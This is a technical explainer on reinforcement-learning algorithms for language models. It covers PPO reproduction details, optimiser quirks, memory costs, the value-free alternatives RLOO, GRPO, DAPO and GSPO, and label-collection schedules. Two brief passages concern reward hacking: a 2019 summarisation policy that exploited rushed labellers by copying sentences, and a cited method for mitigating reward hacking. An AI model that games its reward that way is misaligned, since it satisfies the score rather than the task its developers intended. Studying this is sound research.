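| Setting | PPO2 default | Ziegler and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
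|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | default | 0.2 |
| λ | 0.95 | default | 0.95 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Minibatches per pass | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount γ | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.5 | default | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ (style), 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ (summaries) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The learning rate fell by a factor of 21 to 100, which is unsurprising because further training can easily damage a pretrained network. The settings most specific to PPO didn't change. This is fairly strong evidence that the algorithm was general enough to reuse, although it doesn't show that 0.2 and 0.95 were the best values for text.

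### What the reproductions had to match

The 2023 Hugging Face post reproduced the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code on the style tasks almost exactly. The original code was awkward to run for comparison because it used an old version of TensorFlow, part of the data was corrupted or lost, and it only worked on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs, which only Amazon rented out.

The post lists twenty implementation details. Roughly a third, such as the minibatch loop, the learning-rate schedule and separate random seeds for parallel processes, would also appear in PPO code for games. Most of the rest concern text or the reward model.

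Reward normalisation happens at the boundary between the two stages. The code measures the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the reference model's responses, then rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the raw scores had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, it would multiply them by 0.25 and subtract 0.5. Without this step, the same β could impose a strict penalty with one reward model and a negligible one with another.

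PPO then applies another rescaling, which the post calls whitening. Within each minibatch, the code divides the rewards by their standard deviation while keeping their mean, and it shifts and scales the advantages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Advantage whitening is common in PPO implementations, but reward whitening turned out to be optional. In Huang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, whitening the rewards produced shorter summaries that a GPT-3.5 judge preferred less often, but summaries of similar length did about equally well with or without it.

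GPUs process prompts of different lengths in batches, so the code pads the short ones with a dummy token, a step most games don't require. The model must ignore the dummy tokens and number the real ones as if the padding weren't there, or it will assign the wrong probabilities. Many developers reuse the end-of-text token as padding for convenience. Huang and colleagues advised against this because training ignores padding, and a model that never trains on the end-of-text token often doesn't learn to stop generating text.

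The reward also depends on whether the policy ends its text. The reward model computes a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the end-of-text token. In one example from 2024, that number was 0.65, while the numbers at earlier tokens were mostly between −2 and −7 and were not meaningful. A summary that never ends therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, which also taught the policy to finish in time. The 2019 code applied a cruder version of this rule, giving −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

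In the 2019 code, the value prediction is an extra output of the policy network, called a value head. Its weights start at zero, so every prediction is initially zero. Random weights would have introduced arbitrary baselines into the earliest updates. By 2020, OpenAI was initializing the value network as a copy of the reward model, which had already learned something about what makes a good summary. Huang and colleagues did the same.

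Two other details affect the probabilities in PPO's ratio. OpenAI sampled text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens likelier still, so the code has to apply the same temperature when it computes log-probabilities. In an informal test without this correction, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance got worse. The code also switches off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy would give the same token a slightly different probability each time, so the ratio would differ from 1 even before any update. The 2017 paper, however, gave TRPO's incompatibility with dropout as one reason for developing PPO.

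The adaptive KL coefficient in the RLHF code comes partly from the 2017 paper, which included a version of PPO that doubled or halved a KL coefficient to hit a target divergence from π_old. The RLHF code instead measures divergence from the reference model and adjusts β in much smaller steps. On the style tasks, the reproduction used a target divergence of 6.

The 2023 post did not reproduce the summarisation tasks. One run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000, at about $31 an hour for the machine, and the training was brittle. The reward rose, but the policy seemed to overfit instead of learning to copy well-chosen sentences, as OpenAI's had. The 2024 reproduction did better with newer models and hardware. It used one learning rate throughout, including for the reward model, and GPT-3.5 preferred its best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of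 the time. Two runs with 1-billion-parameter models went wrong, producing text without spaces. The penalised reward in those runs was higher than in the successful ones, so PPO itself had worked.

### The Adam optimiser

The most surprising mismatch was in a part that hardly anyone would think of as belonging to PPO. Both OpenAI's code and the reproduction used Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into changes of weights. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. Leaving out corrections that the two versions share, it changes each weight in proportion to

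m / (√v + c)

where c is a small constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main machine learning frameworks at the time, both let the user set a parameter called epsilon, for example to 10⁻⁵. In TensorFlow, c equals epsilon. In PyTorch, c equals epsilon times √(1 − dᵗ), where t is the number of updates so far and d is the rate at which v forgets old gradients, usually 0.999. At the first update this factor is 0.03, so PyTorch's c is about 32 times smaller. After 1,000 updates the factor is 0.8, and the two versions nearly agree. (A run as long as OpenAI's on the style tasks has about 7,800 updates.)

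A smaller c has little effect on weights with large gradients but allows much bigger steps for weights with tiny gradients. PyTorch's Adam therefore updates the policy more aggressively when it has just started to change. To isolate the effect, the Hugging Face team replayed recorded data from OpenAI's code and compared the policies after the first two epochs of training. They also wrote a PyTorch optimiser that follows TensorFlow's formula.

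| After two epochs | OpenAI's code (TensorFlow Adam) | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With the same nominal setting, PyTorch's Adam produced about six times the KL divergence and 4.4 times as much clipping. One token became 81% more likely, far outside the 20% clipping range. Clipping can't prevent this because it only removes the incentive to go further and doesn't limit the size of a step.

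The problem was worse with larger models. The two optimisers gave similar results in full training runs with the smallest GPT-2, but with GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam caused early spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one sentiment run.

This finding is evidence against treating RLHF components as simply interchangeable. A developer could copy PPO's equations and every published setting and still get different training, because the same parameter name meant different things in two libraries. But any algorithm that uses Adam is exposed to the same problem, including one designed specifically for RLHF. The table also shows that clipping affected fewer than one ratio in 200 at this early stage in OpenAI's own code, so PPO's most distinctive feature had very little effect.

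### Four networks in memory

PPO for a small robot needs a policy and a value function, which can share a network. RLHF adds a reward model and a reference model, both frozen, and all four are typically language models of similar size. The documentation of Swift, a library for training language models, lists the same four. Huang and colleagues count three or four, because a value head on the policy network, as in the 2019 code, removes the need for a separate value model.

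For their 6.9-billion-parameter runs on eight H100 GPUs, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models to the computer's main memory, because all four networks would have roughly filled each GPU's 80 gigabytes. Their software kept a full copy of the weights on every GPU. At two bytes per weight, each network takes 13.8 gigabytes, so the four take 55. Training the policy and the value network also requires gradients, Adam's running averages and a more precise copy of the weights, which typically take about 14 bytes per weight. Split across the eight GPUs, these add 24 gigabytes to each, bringing the total to 79 before counting the intermediate results that training has to store. Moving the reference and reward models, which are not trained, frees about 28 gigabytes per GPU.

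The value network accounts for roughly a third of the 79 gigabytes. It is also the only one of the four networks that serves solely to reduce noise, so it was an obvious one to remove to save memory. By 2025, large training runs were using methods without a value network, some of which appear in the project notes of OpenRLHF, another training library. Besides memory, training requires computation, because the policy must generate new responses throughout and the other networks must process them.

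### Mathematics, code and defaults

PPO's mathematics needed almost no changes for language models. The ratio, the clipped objective, the value loss and generalised advantage estimation use the same formulas whether training a robot in 2017 or a summariser in 2024, and treating tokens as actions required no new theory. The values of ε and λ also carried over. RLHF's developers therefore didn't have to invent an algorithm, and probably avoided much of the work of tuning one.

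The evidence for code reuse is weaker. The training function in *ppo2.py* requires an environment that runs many copies of a game or simulation in parallel, and its built-in networks are small standard types. It does not handle prompts, padding or a frozen reference model. In the code that OpenAI released with the 2019 paper, the files that the Hugging Face post cites for the minibatch loop, KL penalty, whitening and value loss are all part of the language-model project, not Baselines. Ziegler and colleagues apparently used the library mainly as a template, rewriting PPO2's training loop for a language model.

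The 2019 code inherited some of the library's implementation choices along with the template. For example, it limits how far the value predictions can move in one batch, much as PPO limits the policy. Stable Baselines descends from the same library, and according to a comment in its *Source code for stable_baselines.ppo2.ppo2*, this limit comes from OpenAI Baselines and was not in the original PPO. Huang and colleagues' 2024 settings still include it.

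The developers' new work was mostly connecting text to the algorithm, which meant handling sampling, padding, stopping rules, score normalisation and frozen models. A purpose-built algorithm would have needed nearly all of this too, so it is hard to attribute this work to modularity. Choosing PPO in particular added a value network and the need to handle probability ratios and dropout carefully.

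Later developers who used Hugging Face's library TRL could take PPO off the shelf without adapting it to text themselves, because OpenAI and the people who reproduced its work had already done so. The library's PPO documentation, *PPO Trainer*, lists OpenAI's two language-model projects and the two reproductions as references, but not Baselines.

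## Simpler alternatives to PPO: REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO and their successors

When ChatGPT appeared, developers widely understood that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO, and many built on the same algorithm. Lambert recounts that over the next few years, several research projects got good results from algorithms closer to REINFORCE. These algorithms save memory by not using a value network, and they estimate the advantage more simply. Most of them differ from one another by only a term or two.

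### Which parts of PPO a language model needs

A robot's policy usually starts with random weights, so its early gradient estimates are very noisy and one bad update can ruin the policy. PPO's value network reduces the noise, and clipping discourages large updates. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that neither problem is serious in RLHF, because the policy starts as a strong pretrained model. At each step, such a model puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens, so in practice it chooses among far fewer tokens than its vocabulary contains.

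They tested this by changing parts of PPO one at a time, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They first varied λ, which sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the value network. They tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The policy earned the highest reward at λ = 1, and the reward fell steadily as λ decreased. The bias from the value network apparently hurt training more than the reduction in noise helped. They then switched off clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and the policy learned about as well as before, or slightly better.

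Ahmadian and colleagues also questioned whether each token should count as an action. The reward model scores only complete responses, and the policy's own choices fully determine what comes after each token, so an algorithm can treat the whole response as one action. It then needs only one baseline per prompt, the expected score of a response, which it can estimate by averaging the scores of several sampled responses. A language model can answer the same prompt as many times as the developers' budget allows, whereas a robot can rarely return to exactly the same situation.

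### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

If the whole response y is one action, REINFORCE estimates the gradient as

(R(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y | x)

where R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The simplest baseline b is a running average of all the rewards so far. It's a crude choice when prompts differ in difficulty, since a mediocre response to an easy prompt can still beat the average. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which dates from 2019, samples k responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

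Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

∇J ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the estimate unbiased, because a valid baseline can't depend on the action in question.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO and other methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues, starting from Llama or the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. For each combination of dataset and model, every method that needs a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each method won.

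| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a value network, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but the largest gap is probably due as much to that particular PPO run as to PPO itself. On the Llama dialogues, the PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that PPO had converged on very short replies. RLOO also sampled more responses per prompt. Plain REINFORCE, without this advantage, still beat PPO by 3 points on summaries, where PPO did reasonably well. This is decent evidence that RLHF doesn't need PPO's extra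 components, though GPT-4 was the only judge and the experiments didn't examine over-optimisation.

The same experiments included RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. With four responses per prompt, RLOO won 61.9% of comparisons on average and RAFT 59.5%. When the researchers added random noise to the reward model's scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's at the higher noise levels, because noise can easily change which response scores highest. The algorithm used in the policy stage therefore affects how much damage errors from the reward stage do.

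### GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar idea at about the same time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the value network with the average score of a group of responses. Apart from the memory, DeepSeek's researchers worried that a value network is hard to train when only the last token of a response gets a score. GRPO samples G responses to a prompt and computes

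Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. It gives this advantage to every token in response i and maximises

L(w) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ratioᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ratioᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

minus a KL penalty. Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the response. Compared with RLOO, GRPO adds the clipped ratio, the division by the standard deviation and the division by length, and it moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

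DeepSeek tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a learned reward model and about 144,000 mathematics questions. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so the old and current policies were identical, every probability ratio was 1 and clipping never took effect. In this run, GRPO was effectively REINFORCE with a group baseline and some rescaling.

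The run sampled 64 responses to each question. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than earlier RLHF methods, because it compares each response only with the others in its group. Developers avoid the memory needed for a value network but may use more computation to generate text.

### What the different advantages favour

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", appeared in 2025 and removes two of GRPO's additions, the division by the standard deviation and the division by length. Its advantage is simply

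Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and a verifier scores the correct answer 1 and the other three 0. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other answers, so the correct answer's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer's is 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, 0.25, which gives 0.75 and −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. The table adds a second problem, on which two of the four answers are correct.

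| Method | One correct: right answer | One correct: each wrong answer | Two correct: each right answer | Two correct: each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With groups of four, RLOO's advantages are 4/3 times Dr. GRPO's. The Adam optimiser largely cancels constant factors like this, so the two methods update the policy in the same direction at nearly the same speed. GRPO divides by a different number for each prompt, so it differs from them by more than a constant factor.

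*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to prompts whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and little to evenly split ones, which carry more information. This criticism holds for the rarer answers in a group. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the division multiplies the advantage of a lone success by about 3 in a group of 8, and by up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

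For the group as a whole, the objection is too strong. The absolute values of GRPO's advantages sum to 2G times the standard deviation of the rewards, which is still largest when the group is evenly split between correct and incorrect answers. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the sum is 66% of what it would be with four correct answers, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore still gives more total weight to prompts with evenly split answers than to those with nearly uniform ones, but the difference is smaller than under Dr. GRPO.

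RLOO maximises the average of p over all prompts, where p is the policy's probability of answering a prompt correctly. For large groups, and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead, a result that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces to earlier work. The derivative of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the same improvement in p counts for more when p is close to 0 or 1. Going from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the function's value, while going from 50% to 55% adds 0.10.

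It's unclear whether developers should remove this weighting. Someone training a model on problems it almost never solves may want rare successes to count for more. But GRPO gives the same extra weight to a rare failure on an easy problem, which might only be a verifier error.

With a learned reward model, the division has a different benefit. Reward models have no natural scale, and GRPO's advantages stay the same if all the scores are multiplied by ten, so a developer can swap in another reward model without rescaling its scores. The drawback is that scores of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the 0.01 difference is noise, GRPO amplifies it into a full-sized update.

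### The effect of response length

Dividing by length causes a separate problem. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and is 100 tokens long, each token gets −0.0058. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets −0.00058. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones.

Dr. GRPO's developers compared the two algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on MATH questions. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO they didn't, and wrong answers in particular were much shorter on the test benchmarks. Some of the extra length in such training runs may therefore come from GRPO's formula, although longer responses are popularly interpreted as a sign that the model is learning to reason more carefully.

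The developers found the same division in the PPO code of several popular libraries, including TRL and OpenRLHF, although the PPO objective doesn't include it. Anyone who used that code unchanged got the same bias. The developers suspected that the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, removing the division changes the scale of the loss by a factor of about 1,000 to 30,000. Dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length, avoids both the bias and the sudden change of scale.

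### DAPO: clipping range and uninformative groups

In early 2025, many teams were trying to reproduce the results of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary GRPO and scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same starting model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that raised their score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

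| Version, each including the changes above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace groups with identical scores | 50 |

The clipping change addresses a loss of variety during GRPO training, when the responses to some prompts became nearly identical and left the algorithm little to compare. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit mainly holds back unlikely tokens, including ones that might start a better line of reasoning. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability to 1.28 but keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would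 let training eliminate unlikely tokens faster.

In every method that uses a group average, a group whose answers all get the same score, such as when all are correct or all are wrong, has zero advantages and contributes nothing. As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, so the effective batch shrinks. DAPO discards such groups and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. This change made the largest difference in the table, though the changes were added in a fixed order, and a different order might have altered how much each appeared to contribute.

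*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this filter for steering training towards problems of medium difficulty, but GRPO already has this bias. With 16 responses per prompt, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time produces no correct answer in 85% of groups. DAPO discards those groups, but they would have contributed nothing under GRPO either. The filter doesn't help with hard problems, which need more samples per prompt, so *Reinforce-Ada* proposes adapting the number of samples to the prompt.

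Discarding groups also distorts the baseline. In the same example, the remaining groups have an average success rate of nearly 7%, although the true rate is 1%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. But RLOO's gradient is still unbiased when averaged over all groups, including those that contribute zero.

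DAPO's filter can also add a lot of computation. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 steps with GRPO and, separately, with DAPO. GRPO averaged 37.9 on five mathematics benchmarks and used 528 GPU-hours, while DAPO averaged 39.8 and used 905. Generating responses took 104 seconds per step with GRPO and 192 with DAPO. Because the experiment fixed the number of steps, it can't show whether GRPO would have matched DAPO's score given the same amount of computation.

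Zhao and colleagues proposed a small network that predicts, before any sampling, which prompts will be too easy or too hard. GRPO with this predictor scored 39.4, and DAPO with the predictor in place of its own filter scored 40.3, each using about 530 GPU-hours. At this scale, developers could get DAPO's benefits without most of the compute it normally requires. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the predictor improved GRPO less, by 0.3 to 1.5 points depending on the dataset.

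### GSPO and CISPO: correcting for an outdated policy

Large training runs usually make several updates from each batch, so the ratios between the current and old policies matter again. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) blamed GRPO's use of a separate ratio for each token for training runs at Alibaba that collapsed and couldn't be rescued, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings. They argued that reweighting by a ratio corrects for outdated samples only on average over many samples, but GRPO has just one sample of each token in its context, so the ratios add noise that builds up over long responses.

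The problem was worst for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response. A token's probability could therefore change sharply even though the weights had barely changed. Alibaba's Qwen team had previously dealt with this by recording which experts the old policy used and making the current policy use the same ones when computing the ratios. This required extra memory and communication.

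Their new algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), uses one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = (π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x))^(1/|yᵢ|)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a four-token response has ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 and a positive advantage. With a clipping range of 0.2, GRPO drops the first token from the update and weights the others by 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. GSPO would weight all four tokens by the geometric mean, about 1.02, if that value is within its own clipping range.

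That range has to be very narrow because an average over many tokens rarely moves far from 1. Zheng and colleagues used limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. The upper limit lets a 1,000-token response become about 1.5 times as likely before clipping applies, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely. GSPO therefore doesn't hold the probability of a complete response within a fixed range, and its ratio isn't the exact correction for outdated samples. The team used the geometric mean because the exact ratio would swing wildly when the probabilities of a few tokens changed.

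In their comparison on the 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO learned faster than GRPO for the same amount of computation, without the workaround for experts that GRPO still needed. The researchers had tuned GRPO's clipping range to make the comparison fair. GSPO learned more even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO and so used less of its data.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested why GSPO works, using a model of the same type and size. It compared a version that kept both the sequence-ratio weight and the clipping with one that kept only the clipping, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out responses that the current policy has moved too far from, rather than from the reweighting that motivated the method.

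Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping unnecessary, but their conditions differed from those in the GSPO and DAPO experiments. In Ahmadian's experiments, policies stayed close to the ones that had generated the data, and responses were short. GSPO's experiments made four updates per batch and involved long reasoning, while DAPO's made 16 updates per batch. Clipping, PPO's protection against large updates, became useful again as developers began reusing data more heavily.

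CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced in 2025, addresses a different problem with clipping. The tokens that clipping drops from the update are often rare ones, such as a "wait" or "however" at a turning point in the reasoning. CISPO clips the weight but keeps the token:

clip(ratioᵢₜ) Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢₜ | x, yᵢ₁…yᵢₜ₋₁)

CISPO treats the clipped ratio as a constant, so the gradient comes only from the log-probability. In the four-token example, with an upper limit of 1.2, the first token would count with a weight of 1.2, whereas GRPO would ignore it. CISPO keeps information from every token, but it also keeps raising the probability of tokens that have already become much more likely. GSPO, by contrast, can discard a whole response. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit, and instead applies the correction at several levels, including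 segments of the response.

### Does PPO still work?

PPO, which uses a value network, can also do well at long reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University applied ordinary PPO, with λ = 1 and no KL penalty, to pretrained models on reasoning problems. Training was stable and more efficient than DeepSeek's comparable run. Their choice of λ agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that PPO did best when the advantage estimate relied least on the value network's intermediate predictions.

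The algorithms are hard to rank because the people who compare them have usually just invented one of them, and because settings such as λ, the clipping range and the handling of overlong responses can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In DAPO's experiments, ignoring truncated responses improved GRPO by 6 points, three times as much as the new clipping range did. Several teams have successfully dropped the value network, which is strong evidence that developers can do without it, but there is much weaker evidence that any one of the replacements is best.

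### Which methods developers use

DeepSeek kept using GRPO after its mathematics model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a general-purpose model with it, on human preferences as well as on tasks with checkable answers. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta report using GRPO to train models that decide whether posts break the company's rules. They set the KL penalty to zero and borrowed sequence-level normalisation from GSPO. Developers often combine parts of several algorithms in this way.

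Projects outside Alibaba also use GSPO. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a project on writing and answering peer reviews, chose it over GRPO because GRPO has trouble with mixture-of-experts models. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of tasks, uses GSPO for every stage. Dr. GRPO is common in research on RLHF with learned reward models.

Less is known about the leading closed models. According to *DAPO*, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 and even DeepSeek's report on R1, whose weights are public, left out key details of the training. Published methods are a good guide to what open developers use, but the strongest closed models may use different ones.

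### Changing the algorithm without changing the reward

None of the changes from PPO to GSPO required developers to retrain a reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues showed this most clearly by training PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and RAFT against the same one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) writes RLOO as a procedure that takes a finished reward model as an input. Developers could also keep the algorithm when they switched from human preferences to checkable answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, conclude that training on human feedback, AI feedback and verifiers differs mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the structure of the algorithm.

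GRPO removes one of PPO's four networks, the value network. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a verifier and drops the reference model because it has no KL penalty, so only the policy remains.

The stages aren't completely separate, however. DAPO changes the reward, though only by adding a simple formula to the verifier's score that gradually penalizes overlong responses. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on new responses from the policy mixed with 10% old data. It does this because the policy changes during training and an old reward model might no longer score its responses accurately, a problem PPO would also have had.

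*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) modifies Dr. GRPO to give less weight to responses whose advantage would change sign if the reward model were slightly different. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model or access to its training data, but it does need the internal features from which the reward model computes each score, so it won't work if the policy stage receives only the score.

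Modularity made PPO easy to replace, but the replacements worked because the policy starts out capable, the score usually comes at the end of a response, and developers can sample the same prompt many times. The history only partly supports the idea that RLHF succeeded by reusing a standard algorithm. PPO got the field started, and its clipped objective survives in GRPO, but developers ended up with methods tailored to language models and built on a policy gradient that is decades older than RLHF.

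## Training and debugging each stage separately

Ziegler and colleagues reused PPO, so they didn't have to design an algorithm, but their system was still hard to debug. In their 2019 summarisation experiments, they collected human labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy all at once. Although the reward model and the policy were separate networks with separate objectives, a fault in one could ruin the whole run, and the team found it hard to tell where a problem had started. They decided to run the stages one at a time in future.

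### Labelling while the policy trains

Developers can collect labels offline, online or in batches. With offline collection, people compare only the original model's outputs and finish labelling before policy training begins. With online collection, people keep comparing the current policy's outputs while it trains. Batched collection alternates between labelling and training, so each new set of labels covers the latest policy's outputs.

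Ziegler and colleagues collected labels online because a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries may inaccurately score those of a policy that writes differently. Their system started with a set of labels and a first reward model. A schedule set how many labels had to arrive before each of the 2 million PPO episodes, with three quarters of the remaining labels due by the halfway point. Training paused whenever the labellers fell behind. The system retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far.

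This made the software much more complicated and slowed its development, since a bug in the labelling, the reward training or the policy training would break the entire run. The team also struggled to improve one part at a time. To find a fault, they often had to switch briefly to offline mode, for example by training a reward model on its own, then switch back after fixing it.

Label quality also fell. OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), reports that labels typically took about 30 minutes to arrive, so Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had little time to check the answers. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices.

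Weak quality control contributed to the project's worst result. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. The policy mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and labellers could work quickly by approving anything copied. When choosing the best of four summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed 38% of the time (the paper also reports this as 46%). Choosing at random would produce 25% agreement.

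### Freezing the reward model

The team proposed batched collection as a compromise. Developers collect labels on the original model's outputs, fit the reward model, freeze it and train the policy against it. They then collect labels on the new policy's outputs and repeat. Labellers no longer have to answer within minutes, which leaves time to check their work. If the reward model seems to be at fault, developers can work on it alone. Because human labels are expensive, the datasets stay small, so retraining the reward model from scratch in each round takes little compute.

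Batching also makes the reward stage an ordinary supervised learning problem. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that any existing method for choosing batches of examples to label would therefore work for RLHF. Modularity lets developers reuse general-purpose methods in the reward stage as well as the policy stage.

The online system already had the mathematical separation that allows PPO to run on any reward. Its engineering problems came from running all the stages at once. If modularity made RLHF easier to build, much of the benefit probably came from being able to finish one stage before starting the next.

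### What online labels were worth

Ziegler and colleagues measured how much output quality they would lose by collecting labels offline. They trained pairs of policies on the same number of labels and asked people which policy's outputs they preferred.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
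| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Online collection made no real difference on the style tasks but gave better results on both kinds of summary. The figure for Reddit posts is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results table.

Either figure could be due in large part to chance, because runs with human labellers were too expensive to repeat. In the same set of evaluations, the Reddit policy trained online with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels are unlikely to make a policy worse, so randomness in training can probably produce differences of ten points. The online policy also did better on news articles by ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, but the researchers warned that this gap might be largely noise.

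The comparison was also slightly unfair to offline collection. The team had expected to need online labels, so they asked for fast answers even in the offline experiments. The offline policies therefore suffered from rushed labelling without benefiting from up-to-date samples. Still, online collection probably helped with summaries. Agents in the 2017 Atari and robot experiments also did poorly when all the comparisons came at the start.

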